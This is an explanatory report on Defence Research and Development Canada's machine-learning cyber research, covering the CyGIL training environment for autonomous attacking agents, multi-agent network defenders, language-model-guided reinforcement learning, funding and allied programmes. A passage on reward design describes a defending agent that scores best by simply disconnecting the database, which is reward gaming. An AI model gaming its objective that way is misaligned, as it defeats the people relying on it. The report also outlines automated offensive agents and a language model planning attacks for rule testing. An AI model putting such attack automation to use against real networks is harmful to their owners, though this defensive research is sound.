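# Defence Research and Development Canada's research on machine learning in cyber defence and operations

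## What is DRDC's cyber research for, and who takes part in it?

Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC) is the research agency of Canada's Department of National Defence. Its scientists work for the department and the Canadian Armed Forces on subjects from the steel in warship hulls to treatments for nerve agents. A small part of the agency works on cyber defence, which protects military computers and networks against intruders, and on cyber operations, which also include actions against an opponent's networks. Some of this research uses machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data or practice instead of following rules written by a programmer. DRDC's researchers have trained programs to attack and defend test networks, used machine learning to analyse software, and studied how an attacker might fool machine-learning systems.

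DRDC's cyber research is meant to help the department protect Canada's systems and those of its allies against cyber attacks, and to give the country a means of deterrence. Jaspinder Komal, the assistant deputy minister who heads DRDC, described these aims in *Continental Defence S&T Initiatives* (Komal, 2025), a briefing at the Royal Military College of Canada. In his slides, he does not specify whether deterrence means defences good enough to discourage an attack or the means to respond to one.

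### Ottawa and Valcartier

DRDC has seven research centres, from Nova Scotia to Alberta, and sorts its expertise into 47 "capabilities". Two of them have "cyber" in their names in DRDC's undated catalogue, the *Research and Development (R&D) Capability Portfolio*. The first, "cyber operations", belongs to the Ottawa Research Centre, which also handles electronic warfare (intercepting, locating and jamming radio and radar signals). The Ottawa group's research covers both offence and defence, since it develops techniques to "sense, analyze, influence and exploit communications networks" and ways to secure the wired and wireless networks the forces use.

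The second, "platform cyber warfare", belongs to Valcartier, near Quebec City. In military usage, a platform is a ship, aircraft or vehicle, and the catalogue places the group's work in the "cyber-physical environment", where computers control machinery. Valcartier therefore has a cyber role, but a different one from Ottawa's. The size of each group is unclear. DRDC's leaflet for prospective partners, *Work with the national leader in defence and security science and technology* (2026), lists research on the electromagnetic spectrum under Ottawa and information systems, optronics and combat systems under Valcartier, but doesn't mention cyber under either.

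The fullest public description of DRDC's cyber research in Ottawa is a recruitment page, *DND/NSERC Research Trainee Matching Program opportunities*. It lists openings for research trainees to join projects in DRDC's laboratories under an arrangement with the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, the federal body that funds university research in those fields. The entry for Ottawa's cyber section begins with automating attack and defence by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The section is building its own cyber range, a closed network for practice, where attacking and defending programs can train alone or against each other. It is also interested in applying large language-processing models to cyber defence. Another project looks for ways to measure cyber operations, including the damage an attack would do to its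 target. The remaining projects deal with military use of 5G and with low-orbit satellites. The page is good evidence that these projects exist, but it doesn't show how well the programs perform.

### Programmes and money

DRDC was interested in automated network defence before it adopted its present methods. In the 2000s, its Joint Network Defence and Management System project (JNDMS) aimed to combine information about a network's machines, their weaknesses and current incidents in one picture for the people in charge. The Automated Computer Network Defence project (ARMOUR) followed in the 2010s. It aimed to produce software that would work out how an attacker could move through a network and then propose or apply a countermeasure. Learning agents also address the problem of choosing a response.

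Two sources of funding are relevant to the current work. DRDC's baseline science programme pays for research in every field, and Komal put it at $40 million to $60 million a year (all sums are in Canadian dollars). The other source is much larger, a continental defence research plan worth $4.2 billion over 20 years. The plan is part of the modernization of NORAD, the joint Canadian and American command that watches for threats to North America from the air. Most of its twelve initiatives are about radar, satellites, missiles, drones and the Arctic, but the eighth is "Cyber Intelligence and Operations".

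The cyber initiative's approved budget in January 2025 was $23 million. The slides give amounts for ten of the twelve initiatives, and cyber had about 3 per cent of the $758 million total. Only two of the ten had less: a study of further uses for radar sites ($4 million) and space domain awareness ($7 million). The broad initiative on all-domain awareness had $225 million, and its seven research threads include one on "algorithmic warfare" and one that is classified. Either might include cyber work, so the $23 million may not cover everything DRDC spends on the subject.

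It is a poor guide to machine learning too, for the opposite reason. The initiative covers five lines of work:

- research on software vulnerabilities, to anticipate disruptive attacks
- hardware forensics and the detection of counterfeit parts
- defences for the older technology in existing platforms
- systems that keep working under attack
- automation technologies for cyber operations

Learning agents fit best under the last of these, and machine learning could help with the first. Komal did not break down the money or say how many years it covers.

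The 2026 documents show more change in organization than in cyber funding. DRDC's leaflet puts the 20-year total at $4.23 billion, including $1.28 billion for the four fiscal years from 2024-25 to 2027-28, but does not divide either figure among the initiatives. In DRDC's annual review, *Impact Report 2025* (2026), Komal wrote that the agency had begun to choose priorities for a second phase of NORAD research and had opened a new research pavilion at Valcartier. The review's only explicit reference to cyber operations, which does not mention machine learning, is about help with moving software obtained through an American special operations partnership onto sensor hardware.

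The new body is BOREALIS, the Bureau of Research, Engineering and Advanced Leadership in Innovation and Science. It is meant to steer Canada's more than 130 federal innovation programmes towards defence and security needs. DRDC houses its joint programme office, according to the Government of Canada's *Bureau of Research, Engineering and Advanced Leadership in Innovation and Science (BOREALIS)*. The first large sums have gone to fields other than cyber. In February, National Defence's *Government of Canada launches Call for Proposals* (2026) announced up to $50 million over two years for secure research hubs in quantum technology and uncrewed systems.

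DRDC's own statements of its priorities are consistent with this. Defence Stories' *A new chapter for Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC)* (2026), a short article from the department, put NORAD modernization first for 2026 and gave Arctic radar as its example. Three months later, Defence Stories' *The future is now at DRDC* (2026) did list "cyber-defence and threat detection" among the agency's uses of artificial intelligence, which it has explored since 2000. The article gives no detail on either use, and the longer version is on the department's internal network.

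### Who defends the networks

DRDC does research, while the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, is largely responsible for the day-to-day defence of the federal government's networks. CSE had 4,178 employees in the year to March 2026. It intercepts foreign communications, and its Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre) warns, advises and helps organizations under attack. The Cyber Centre responded to 3,216 incidents that year, 1,528 of them in the federal government, according to CSE's *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026).

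CSE also has legal authority to act against foreign networks. It can run defensive cyber operations, which protect important Canadian systems during a major incident when other measures have fallen short, and active ones, which disrupt foreign threats before they do harm. The Minister of National Defence must approve both types. The Minister of Foreign Affairs must consent to an active operation but need only be consulted on a defensive one. In 2025, for example, the Cyber Centre noticed a phishing campaign (fraudulent messages designed to obtain access) against federal institutions. CSE's intelligence staff identified the attackers' tools, and a defensive operation then disrupted the campaign's infrastructure.

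On 30 November 2026, the Canadian government disclosed several weeks of unauthorized activity in its networks, apparently by attackers with AI-enabled tools. It had not identified the attackers when ABC News published *Carney says data compromised in Canadian cyberattack* (2026) the next day. A breach affected about 125,000 documents, according to SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026).

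The military has its own organization, the Canadian Armed Forces Cyber Command, which was established in September 2024. Daniel (2025), the command's public affairs officer, wrote in *CAFCYBERCOM marks one year of cyber defence excellence* that it brought cyber operations, signals intelligence and joint electronic warfare under one commander. CSE carries out its foreign cyber operations in close cooperation with the command, and many of the command's members work within CSE's operations. The command's task suggests that it is the obvious military user of DRDC's cyber research, but this is an inference, and the public documents do not trace any particular DRDC program to the command.

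Joint research between DRDC and CSE is harder to document. The clearest link is BOREALIS, an office housed at DRDC that exists to bring new technology to both the armed forces and CSE. CSE is therefore a customer of the office, which is a much weaker link than running experiments with DRDC. Little joint work on machine learning is public, but both organizations do classified research, so outsiders can infer almost nothing from this about how much exists.

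CSE has its own public AI programme. The Cyber Centre's Frontier AI Lab works with experts from government, universities and industry to test the most capable commercial models on defensive work. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *An introduction to the Communications Security Establishment Canada's work on artificial intelligence* describes the lab's trial of an automated method for writing detection rules, the instructions monitoring software uses to recognize suspicious activity. Its account does not mention DRDC.

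The trial used two language models. Opus 4.8 read published research on software flaws and drafted a rule to detect attacks that exploit them. Mythos planned an attack, prepared a test laboratory and ran variants of the attack to test the rule. Opus 4.8 then revised the rule, and the cycle repeated until the rule worked and raised few false alarms on real data. In one case the original rule caught two of five variants and the revised rule caught all five, although an attacker who hid commands inside an encrypted connection could still have escaped it. Human analysts reviewed the results before any rule went into use. The trial produced eight new rules, and the method took under an hour for work that normally takes several hours to a week.

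The Cyber Centre calls these two models the blue team and the red team, the same colours DRDC uses for its defending and attacking programs. The similarity is mostly in the names, because the Cyber Centre gave general-purpose models a task in words, whereas a reinforcement learning agent of the kind DRDC describes learns by practising on a network.

### Allied arrangements

In September 2024 DRDC announced an agreement with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American military, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the British defence ministry. The agreement covers artificial intelligence, the information domain, cyber, and secure and resilient systems, according to the notice in DRDC's *Defence Research and Development Canada News*. The three agencies agreed to develop, test and evaluate technology together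 and to exchange findings, according to ITPro's *UK, US, and Canadian defense agencies team up to drive cybersecurity research*.

One joint project, Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments (CASTLE), was already under way at the time. It trains AI to defend networks without human direction against advanced persistent threats, which are skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time. Researchers under the agreement were also building test beds that imitate the layout of a network, to develop defensive software that could assess a threat, classify it and generate a response faster than current tools. DRDC's Ottawa section describes very similar work on its recruitment page. ITPro does not report Canada's part in CASTLE, or whether DRDC supplied agents, a test network or money.

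Two older channels are multinational. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP) lets Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share defence research. In its public CAGE challenges, teams submit agents to defend a simulated network, CybORG. NATO's Science and Technology Organization works through research groups, in which specialists from member countries study a common problem for a few years and write a report. One group studied deep learning for cyber defence. Countries contribute their own people and programmes to both channels, so when a result has authors from several countries, one laboratory may have done more of the work than another.

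### How an agent learns to attack or defend

A small invented network helps explain the technical vocabulary. It has three machines: an office laptop, a file server and a database of operational plans. The laptop can reach the file server, and only the file server can reach the database. An intruder has just taken over the laptop.

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes this network, chooses an action and receives a reward. The red agent plays the intruder and might scan for other machines, try a stolen password or copy a file. The blue agent plays the defender and might inspect a machine, disconnect it or restore it from a clean copy. Each agent observes only what a real intruder or defender could plausibly know. The database doesn't appear in red's observations until red has taken the file server and scanned from there. Blue receives an alert about a strange login on the laptop,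 which may be an attack or an employee who mistyped a password.

The reward is a number that the researchers attach to the results of an action. DRDC explains the principle in its recruitment page, in a project about military staffing: a reward that the user defines is the measure of how good an action was, and the method changes the actions so as to increase it. Red might receive 100 points for copying the plans and lose 1 point for every action. A route that takes four actions then earns 96 points, and one that takes ten earns 90, so red has a reason to be quick. Many algorithms also discount later rewards. They maximize

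G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first action, r₂ for the second, and so on, and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.95, the 100 points are worth about 86 if they come with the fourth action and 63 if they come with the tenth.

An episode is one complete run, from the starting state until red succeeds or the agents reach a limit of, say, 20 steps. The network then returns to its starting state for the next episode, but the agent keeps its policy, the rule that turns an observation into an action. The policy is usually a neural network, a large adjustable formula, and it can output a probability for each action. An untrained blue agent might give every action the same chance after the alert about the laptop. Thousands of episodes later, it might disconnect the laptop seven times in ten and inspect it first in the other three, because those choices led to better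 totals.

An agent trained on a badly chosen reward will behave badly. Suppose that blue loses points only when red controls the database, at 10 points per step. The best policy is then to disconnect the database at the start and leave it off. This scores zero, the highest possible score, but the owners can't use the plans. If blue also loses 1 point for every step in which a machine is offline, the same policy loses 20 points over an episode. Disconnecting the laptop for three steps while cleaning it loses only 3, so the penalty for lost service makes this more careful defence the better policy.

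The opponent also affects the policy a blue agent learns. A blue agent that always faces the same red agent may learn little beyond that agent's behaviour. Training the two against each other gives blue more varied opposition, but it makes the problem harder because each side's best move keeps changing as the other improves.

All this practice needs somewhere to happen. In an emulation, the three machines are virtual computers with real operating systems, and red's scan is a real scan with a real tool. In a simulation, the machines are entries in a program, and the scan is a line of code that looks up the answer. The difference in speed is enormous. Take 10,000 episodes of 20 steps, or 200,000 actions. At 30 seconds an action, an emulation would need 69 days; at a thousandth of a second, a simulation would finish in 200 seconds. (These timings are illustrative, but the gap between the two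 methods is the reason that DRDC's training environment, CyGIL, has a version of each.)

The drawback of simulation is that the agent learns whatever the programmer assumed. If the simulated laptop goes offline the instant blue disconnects it, blue will learn that it can safely wait for a second alert. On a real network, the same command might take a minute, and by then the intruder could be on the file server.

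## How does DRDC train agents on realistic networks?

DRDC's Ottawa researchers train agents in the Cyber Gym for Intelligent Learning (CyGIL). They described it in papers from 2021 to 2023, some with co-authors from Queen's University and Carleton University. All the papers deal with how to combine the realism of emulation with the speed of simulation.

Much of the trouble with simulators comes from their simplified actions. Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* that a human attacker may choose among more than ten ways of discovering what is on a network, each suited to different configurations. The simulators of the time offered a single "network discovery" action. An agent that has learned when to pick that action still can't tell which command to run on a real machine, and has never seen what any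 of the commands returns. Writing a more detailed simulator by hand is slow, because the programmer must predict the effect of every action in every configuration.

Specialists still treat the gap between simulators and real networks as a central problem. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a report on a workshop of 25 experts from universities, industry and government, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) warned that an agent that has learned a simulator's quirks may behave unpredictably outside it.

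### Why the researchers began with an attacker

DRDC's stated aim for its red agent is defensive. In *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), Li, El Rami and colleagues proposed using it to find weaknesses in networks and to train the people who defend them. Human red teams already do both jobs, but each member needs years of training, and an exercise takes weeks or months to prepare and run. The results also depend on who is on the team, so a network may survive an exercise only because the team was weak. Training a strong blue agent also requires a strong opponent.

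There was also a practical reason, which is that the red agent's side of the environment is fairly simple to build because the agent observes only what it has found, while a defender may have sensors, logs and alerts from the whole network. Choosing good actions is still hard for a red agent because it has many options and little information.

The work also has offensive uses, because breaking into one's own network for practice takes much the same skills as breaking into someone else's. The researchers wanted a red agent that could operate real tools, and *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) describes agents trained on the emulated network as "directly applicable in the operational theatre." The published experiments all took place on test networks, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone has adapted the agents for a real operation.

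### A live network behind a standard interface

The first version of CyGIL, which later became CyGIL-E, used a running network instead of a simulator. In *CyGIL*, Li, Fayad and Taylor (2021) connected this network to the agent through Gym, a standard software interface from OpenAI that passes observations and rewards to an agent and takes actions back. Most published learning algorithms already work with Gym, so the researchers could try one without rewriting it. To carry out the actions, they used existing software for red team exercises, with more than 270 actions for Windows machines and more than 180 for Linux. The agent chooses each action, which a person normally does in such software.

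At each step, the agent picks an action by its number. The red team software fills in the details, such as an address or an account name, and sends the command to its implants (called "hands"), which are small programs on the machines it already controls. The implants run the command and send back the output. CyGIL extracts any new facts from the output, calculates the reward and gives the agent an updated observation. After each episode, CyGIL cleans up the network and puts the implants back where they started. Every episode begins with one machine already compromised, so the agent doesn't learn how to get in from outside.

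The observation is a table with a row for each machine and another for the whole network. Its columns record details such as the operating system, the accounts found and whether red has an implant on the machine. The table starts nearly blank and fills only with what the agent's actions uncover. The number of rows must not reveal how many machines exist, since a real intruder wouldn't know.

Most entries in the table are 1 for found or 0 for not found. For example, the table might show that red has a password for a machine, while the password itself stays in a separate database until a command needs it. This stops the agent from attaching importance to a particular user name or address. It also limits the number of possible observations, which grows quickly as the table gets larger. With ten yes-or-no columns, one row can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 forms, and nine rows can take 2⁹⁰, or more than 10²⁷.

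In the first test, on four machines, the agent had to find and extract a file. Each action lost the agent 1 point per implant, except the successful final action, which earned 99. After 4,600 training steps, a DQN agent reached the maximum score of 96 by taking three preparatory actions and then the final one. The second, much harder test had nine machines, and the target was the server that manages accounts for the whole network. The agent learned to score 90 to 92, but some actions took a couple of minutes, and episodes averaged 20 to 30 minutes.

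In Li and colleagues' later experiment with nine machines, training took 9 days with DQN and 12 with PPO. That is comparable to the time a human team needs for an exercise, and it may be acceptable for a single agent. But it is far too slow for research, where agents must be retrained repeatedly to compare algorithms and test changes to the reward.

### Building a simulator from logs

CyGIL-S, the simulated version, was the researchers' way out. Instead of writing a simulator, they generated one from CyGIL-E's logs. Each log entry has three parts: the observation before an action, the action, and the observation after it. A program sorts the entries by their first two parts and counts what came next:

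P(o′ | o, a) = N(o, a, o′) / N(o, a)

Here N(o, a, o′) is the number of times that action a, taken at observation o, led to observation o′. N(o, a) is the total number of recorded outcomes of taking a at o. The result is the probability that CyGIL-S will produce o′.

Suppose that in the invented network from the previous section, red controls the laptop, has found the file server and has tried to log in to it 20 times over many episodes. Five attempts succeeded, 14 changed nothing, and one ended with the loss of the laptop, so the probabilities are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. When a simulated agent tries the same login from the same observation, CyGIL-S picks one of these three outcomes at random, using those probabilities, and returns it at once. It needs no information about what a login is, so the same code works for another network or another set of actions, provided that the data format stays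 the same.

CyGIL-S can also join pieces of different episodes. For example, the red agent might take the file server quickly in one logged episode and then wander until the steps run out, while in another it takes the server slowly but goes straight on to the database. If both episodes contain the same observation at the file server, a simulated agent can follow the first up to that point and the second from there. An agent in CyGIL-S can therefore become better than the one that produced the logs.

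A simulated agent will eventually try an action that the logs don't contain, and CyGIL-S then returns the outcome that its designers consider most probable. For a red agent this is usually an unchanged observation, because most untried actions would have failed anyway. In the main experiment, the agent also lost extra points for an action that could not run, which pushed it back towards behaviour recorded in the logs. This rule keeps the red agent from learning attack routes that don't exist, but it can also prevent the agent from finding real ones. For example, if no agent in the emulation ever tried a certain password on the database, the simulated agent cannot discover that it works. Li and colleagues noted that the assumption of no change suits blue agents less well.

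CyGIL-S also makes an approximation that is harder to notice. It sorts outcomes by what the agent has observed, because nobody can record the complete state of a network. If the file server were down for ten minutes, every login in that time would fail on the emulated network, but in CyGIL-S each attempt would have an independent 25 per cent chance of success. Hicks and colleagues advised designers to include in the observation whatever affects the next result, as far as is realistic. A red agent's view is narrow by design, so some error of this kind is unavoidable.

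### Minutes of training, days of data

The main experiment used nine machines in four subnets (separate sections of a network), all running on one laptop. Red had 16 types of action, with several hundred variants once the details were filled in, and again had to take over the server that manages accounts. Success earned 100 points. Each action deducted 1 point per implant, or 8 points per implant if red lacked the information to run it. An episode ended with success or after 80 steps. The best course of action takes six steps, some of which use several implants at once, and loses 8 points, so the best possible return is 92.

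Training to that level took 7 to 20 days in emulation, depending on the algorithm. In CyGIL-S, it took an average of 17.31 minutes with DQN, 25.92 with PPO and 5.76 with C51, a variant of DQN that estimates the full distribution of an action's possible returns rather than only their average. When Li and colleagues moved the trained agents to the emulated network, all followed the best course of action in more than 50 test episodes.

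These figures make the simulator look better than it is because they leave out the time needed to collect the logs. One version of CyGIL-S required a record of 157,000 actions, all carried out in emulation. Ten days of random play did not yield a simulator in which an agent could learn the best policy. A random attacker probably reaches the later stages of an intrusion too rarely to leave a useful record of them. The logs of a full DQN or PPO training session were good enough, but that session had already produced a trained agent.

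CyGIL-S didn't save time on the first agent, but it saved a great deal on later ones because the researchers could test an idea in minutes. For example, they found that an agent limited to 20 steps per episode never settled on a good policy.

The simulator was less reliable for evaluating agents. The logs included virtual machine crashes, which the researchers had left in for realism, and agents met failures more often in the simulator than on the emulated network. Scores in CyGIL-S sometimes fluctuated even after training had stabilized. Li and colleagues concluded that agents should have their final test in CyGIL-E.

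### The training loop

Li and colleagues combined data collection and training in one loop to reduce the time spent on data. They start training an agent in emulation and interrupt it at the first large improvement. They use the logs up to that point to build a rough simulator, where they train a second agent until it stops improving. That agent then explores the emulated network further, which adds better logs for the next simulator. The cycle repeats until an agent performs well enough in emulation.

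| Stage | Where | Algorithm | Time | Average training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | CyGIL-E | DQN | 35.5 hours | −0.9 |
| Second | CyGIL-S | PPO | 29 minutes | 26.5 |
| Third | CyGIL-E | PPO | 1.1 hours | 26.5 |
| Fourth | CyGIL-S | C51 | 4 minutes | 92 |

The first agent still performed poorly after 35.5 hours, though its average score had risen from −912 over 113 episodes and it had found some promising parts of the network. The second agent outperformed it within half an hour but then stopped improving because the rough simulator covered too little. When returned to the emulated network, the second agent went to the promising parts almost immediately. Eight more episodes provided enough new data for a better simulator, in which a C51 agent trained from scratch reached the maximum score in four minutes. The C51 agent then carried out the best course of action in all 50 test runs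 on the emulated network.

At that point the agent training in emulation still needed about ten steps per episode and was far from the best policy. But its logs already contained every part of the best route, so the C51 agent only had to combine those parts. The four stages took about 37 hours, nearly all of it in the first.

In a later comparison by Li and colleagues, training entirely in emulation took over 96 hours, while a loop that began with DQN took about 38 hours and one that began with C51 took about 15. The researchers had chosen C51 because it learned fastest in CyGIL-S, so quick experiments in simulation had shortened the slower training in emulation.

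The evidence for the loop comes from one scenario. The researchers chose when to switch between versions by rule of thumb, and they acknowledged that an agent might learn a mediocre route, although theirs did not. Fifty successful runs show that the policy was reliable on this network, but they are weaker evidence about real networks because the researchers tested the agent on the same emulated machines that had supplied the logs. The experiments also do not include a defender who notices the intrusion and responds.

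### When the network changes

Real networks change constantly, and CyGIL's agents at first handled change poorly. New addresses caused no trouble because the observation did not include addresses. But an agent could fail if it discovered the same machines in a different order, or if one of them ran an extra service. The observation table had room for 100 machines, with 25 items of information on each. A machine found third instead of second occupied a different row, so the policy received a pattern of numbers that had not appeared in training. Often the attack the agent had learned would still have worked, but the agent did not recognize the situation.

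Training on every possible variation would have taken far too long, so Li and colleagues instead removed information from what the agent observes. The sparser observation leaves out individual machines. For each kind of information, it records only whether red has obtained any and whether the last action produced more. A stolen password therefore looks the same to the agent whichever machine it came from. Training in CyGIL-S took about 70 per cent longer with this observation but still less than an hour.

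The researchers trained an agent on the original network and then tested it in emulation on four altered ones. They scrambled the addresses in the first network and changed the machines' names and the order of discovery in the second. They added and removed machines that the attack didn't need in the third, and changed the subnets of machines that it did need in the fourth. The agent made ten runs on each network and completed the attack by the best course of action every time. Its returns sometimes fell below 92 only because some actions failed by chance and the agent had to repeat them.

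All four networks kept the weaknesses that the attack relied on and the connections between the important machines. The agent therefore showed that it could ignore irrelevant changes, but it did not have to find a new way in after someone had repaired a flaw, which is the change a defender would most like to test.

The sparser observation also keeps the agent from choosing targets, because it contains no information about individual machines. Instead, the agent chooses a command and the software sends it from every available implant to every possible target. Li and colleagues call this a "smashing" attack and argue that it suits tactical situations in which an intruder has little time. It is a poor imitation of a patient intruder who tries to stay hidden, so defenders who practised only against this agent would get used to a very noisy opponent. The researchers were working on a third kind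 of observation that would restore some choice of target, but had not settled its design.

All these networks were also variants of a single small one. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) found that earlier studies of defending agents on emulated networks had all been limited to fewer than ten machines, while their own network had 37. They handled changes to the network differently, by describing it as a set of machines and the relations between them, and using a policy that accepts a description of any length. Removing some of the less important machines made no significant difference to their agents' results, though human operators still did best.

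Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) noted in *Crossing the Cyber Divide* that an attacking agent's policy trained on one network layout still gets sharply worse when the layout changes. DRDC's Ottawa section is building a cyber range meant to let agents train both on local machines and in the cloud, but DRDC's recruitment page doesn't say whether it is a successor to CyGIL or how large a network it can hold.

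## Can trained agents defend a network, and do language models help?

Two DRDC scientists, Li Li and Adrian Taylor, have studied blue agents with the Royal Military College of Canada and Polytechnique Montréal. Six of their studies appeared between 2023 and 2026. Each has a lead author from the college and either Li or Taylor as a co-author, so it is hard to tell from these papers how much of DRDC's own effort goes into defence.

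### The network in the CAGE challenges

The agents train in CybORG, the simulator used in TTCP's public CAGE challenges. Most of the Canadian experiments adapt the second challenge, CAGE 2, which has 13 machines in three subnets: user, enterprise and operational. A scripted red agent starts on a user's machine and tries to reach the operational server and stop its service.

At each step, the blue agent picks an action and a machine to use it on. The Analyse action looks for signs of an intruder. Remove ends malicious processes, but it fails against an intruder who has gained administrator rights. Restore reinstalls the machine from a clean copy, which evicts the intruder but interrupts work and loses the agent points. The original game also offers decoys, fake services that waste an attacker's time. The agent can only lose points, so a score of −20 is better than −50.

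In Wiebe, Al Mallah and Li (2023), *Learning Cyber Defence Tactics from Scratch with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the agent learns what to protect from the size of the penalty for each compromised machine. The penalty per step is 0.1 points for a user machine, 1 for most operational machines and 10 for the operational server. A server compromised for five steps therefore means a penalty of 50 points, compared with 3 points for a user machine compromised for thirty.

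### Teams of defenders

A single agent has trouble defending a large network because each extra machine lengthens the observation and adds several possible actions. Wiebe and colleagues instead used two agents, each defending one subnet of a nine-machine network. They compared agents that learned independently with agents trained by QMIX, an algorithm that updates both agents centrally using their combined experience but lets each act alone. Depending on the scenario, the attacker spied on machines, overloaded them or altered their files.

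After two million training steps, both kinds of team beat a hand-written defender in every scenario. Against the spying attacker, the independent agents averaged −26, QMIX −23 and the hand-written defender −66. The hand-written defender was a modest baseline because it needed two turns to detect and restore a machine while the attacker moved on to the next. The independent agents often came close to QMIX, probably because this game did not require the two defenders to coordinate.

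Coordination mattered more in Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025), *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. Each agent saw only its own subnet, and in most of the tests monitoring detected half of the attacks. The agents could send each other one bit per step, and had to learn what to use it for while they learned to defend. During training, the message was an ordinary number, which the sender adjusted using feedback from the receiver. After training, the program rounded the number to 0 or 1, and 0 meant the agent sent nothing.

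At first the messages did not help. In the simplest game with 50 per cent detection, the communicating agents scored −8.2 and QMIX −7.3. Contractor and colleagues then let an agent use Analyse after receiving a message as well as after detecting a threat itself. The communicating agents improved to −6.4, while QMIX barely changed at −7.1. The gap widened when the agents could also block traffic between subnets. On the largest network, the communicating agents then scored −26 and QMIX −43. Part of this advantage may come from the rule that lets agents use Analyse after a message, since QMIX agents send none. The communicating agents did learn to warn each other of port scans, however. Longer messages brought no improvement.

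Popa, Taylor and Al Mallah (2026), in *Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave the defenders different jobs. One could only block traffic and relied on the others to signal when. A newer communication algorithm found a good policy nearly four times faster than the one-bit method on the earlier six-machine network, where the defenders all had the same job. When the researchers moved to harder scenarios, training became unstable in its later stages.

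### New actions and a new scale

Human defenders have options that CAGE 2 lacks. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, returned to a single blue agent, removed the decoys and added three actions. Patch makes an attack on a machine 30 percentage points more likely to fail, and each attack lowers that probability by 35 percentage points. Isolate disconnects a machine, with a penalty of 0.2 to 0.5 points depending on the machine's importance, and Unisolate reconnects it. Isolating a machine does not remove an intruder, so blue must also clean the machine.

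The researchers tried 162 combinations of settings for PPO and 486 for DQN. Averaged over the last ten episodes of five runs, the best PPO agent's reward was −48.5 and the best DQN agent's was −107.7. Each run lasted only 150 episodes, so DQN might have caught up with more training. In CyGIL's red-agent experiments, DQN had reached the best policy sooner than PPO, which suggests that neither algorithm is better for every cyber task.

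Tholl and colleagues also rescaled the reward so that good steps would earn positive points:

r′ = 5(r + 13.1)/13.1 − 2.5

Here r is the original reward for a step, and −13.1 is the lowest reward a random agent received in 100,000 steps. A step without losses now earns 2.5, so a perfect episode of 32 steps earns 80. An episode that would have scored −50 on the old scale scores about 61. The group's later papers report positive scores, apparently on this scale.

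### A language model as teacher

An untrained blue agent starts by acting at random and learns from the damage that results. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) tried to shorten this stage with advice from a language model. They tested four open models, all trained on cyber security text, on 100 invented situations and marked the answers by hand. The best model, Cyber-Risk-Llama-8B, scored 45.5 out of 100 with its better input format. With 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), it is far smaller and weaker than today's leading models.

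The language model often chose machines with "enterprise" in their names over the more important operational server, so the researchers replaced the names with neutral labels. It then favoured whichever machines came first in the prompt, so the researchers listed the machines in order of importance.

During training, the language model reads a description of the network and recommends an action on one machine. At first the program blocks the agent from choosing any other action. It starts to relax this restriction after episode 32, and from episode 64 the agent chooses freely.

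Blocking the alternatives does not change the agent's policy, so the researchers also added a term to its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = −log p

Here p is the probability that the agent's policy gives to the recommended action. The loss falls from about 3.0 to about 0.7 as p rises from 0.05 to 0.5, so training on this term pushes the agent towards the recommendation. The term's weight falls to zero as the agent moves to ordinary reinforcement learning.

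The method made the agent overconfident. After 80 episodes of learning only from the teacher, an agent gave one action a probability of 99.96 per cent. Agents trained without a teacher gave their most likely action a probability of 22 per cent after 100 episodes and 55 per cent after 10,000. The difference arises because the loss keeps falling until p reaches 1, and putting probability on a reasonable second choice does not reduce it. At 99.96 per cent, the agent tries something else about once in 2,500 attempts, so it has little chance to find out that another action works better.

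Tholl and colleagues addressed this by using more of the language model's output. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word. They took the model's probabilities for each action and each machine, multiplied them to get one for each combination, and trained the agent to match the resulting distribution. For example, if the model gave Restore a probability of 0.6 and the file server 0.5, the agent would learn to restore the file server with a probability of about 0.3.

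With this version, the agent started with an average reward of about 55, compared with 25 for an agent without a teacher, and reached a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner. The two agents' final performance was similar, so the benefit was faster training with fewer bad decisions.

That benefit would be much greater on an emulated network. There, 4,500 episodes of 32 steps each come to 144,000 actions, which would take 50 days at 30 seconds an action. The language model took 3.69 seconds per answer on a high-end processor, or about two hours for 64 episodes. Tholl and colleagues left testing this in emulation for future work.

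### Copying the teacher into a small agent

The next study, *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2026), dropped the second stage of training. It used policy distillation to copy the 8-billion-parameter model's choices into an agent with 64,910 parameters. For 240 episodes, the agent followed the model's recommendations and learned only from the loss −log p. After that, it acted alone and stopped learning. Overconfidence matters less here because the agent no longer needs to explore.

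The researchers had first rewritten the prompt so that the language model considered a fixed list of points in order. The model's average reward rose by about 35 per cent, to roughly 70, and the small agent performed about as well.

They then trained an ordinary PPO agent for 50,000 episodes to see whether it would overtake the distilled one. Some of its ten runs did, and after 23,000 episodes their average occasionally did too, but the average never stayed ahead. The distilled agent was steady partly because its policy had stopped changing. A PPO user could also save the best version from a good run, and that version might beat the distilled agent. Distillation's clearer advantage is that it reached a good level in 240 episodes.

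The method also worked on most of nine other simulated networks, which had 4 to 12 machines. The exception was the 7-machine network, where PPO began to outperform the distilled agent at about episode 700. On the networks with 5, 6, 8 and 9 machines, PPO had roughly caught up by episode 1,250. The distilled agents varied less from run to run.

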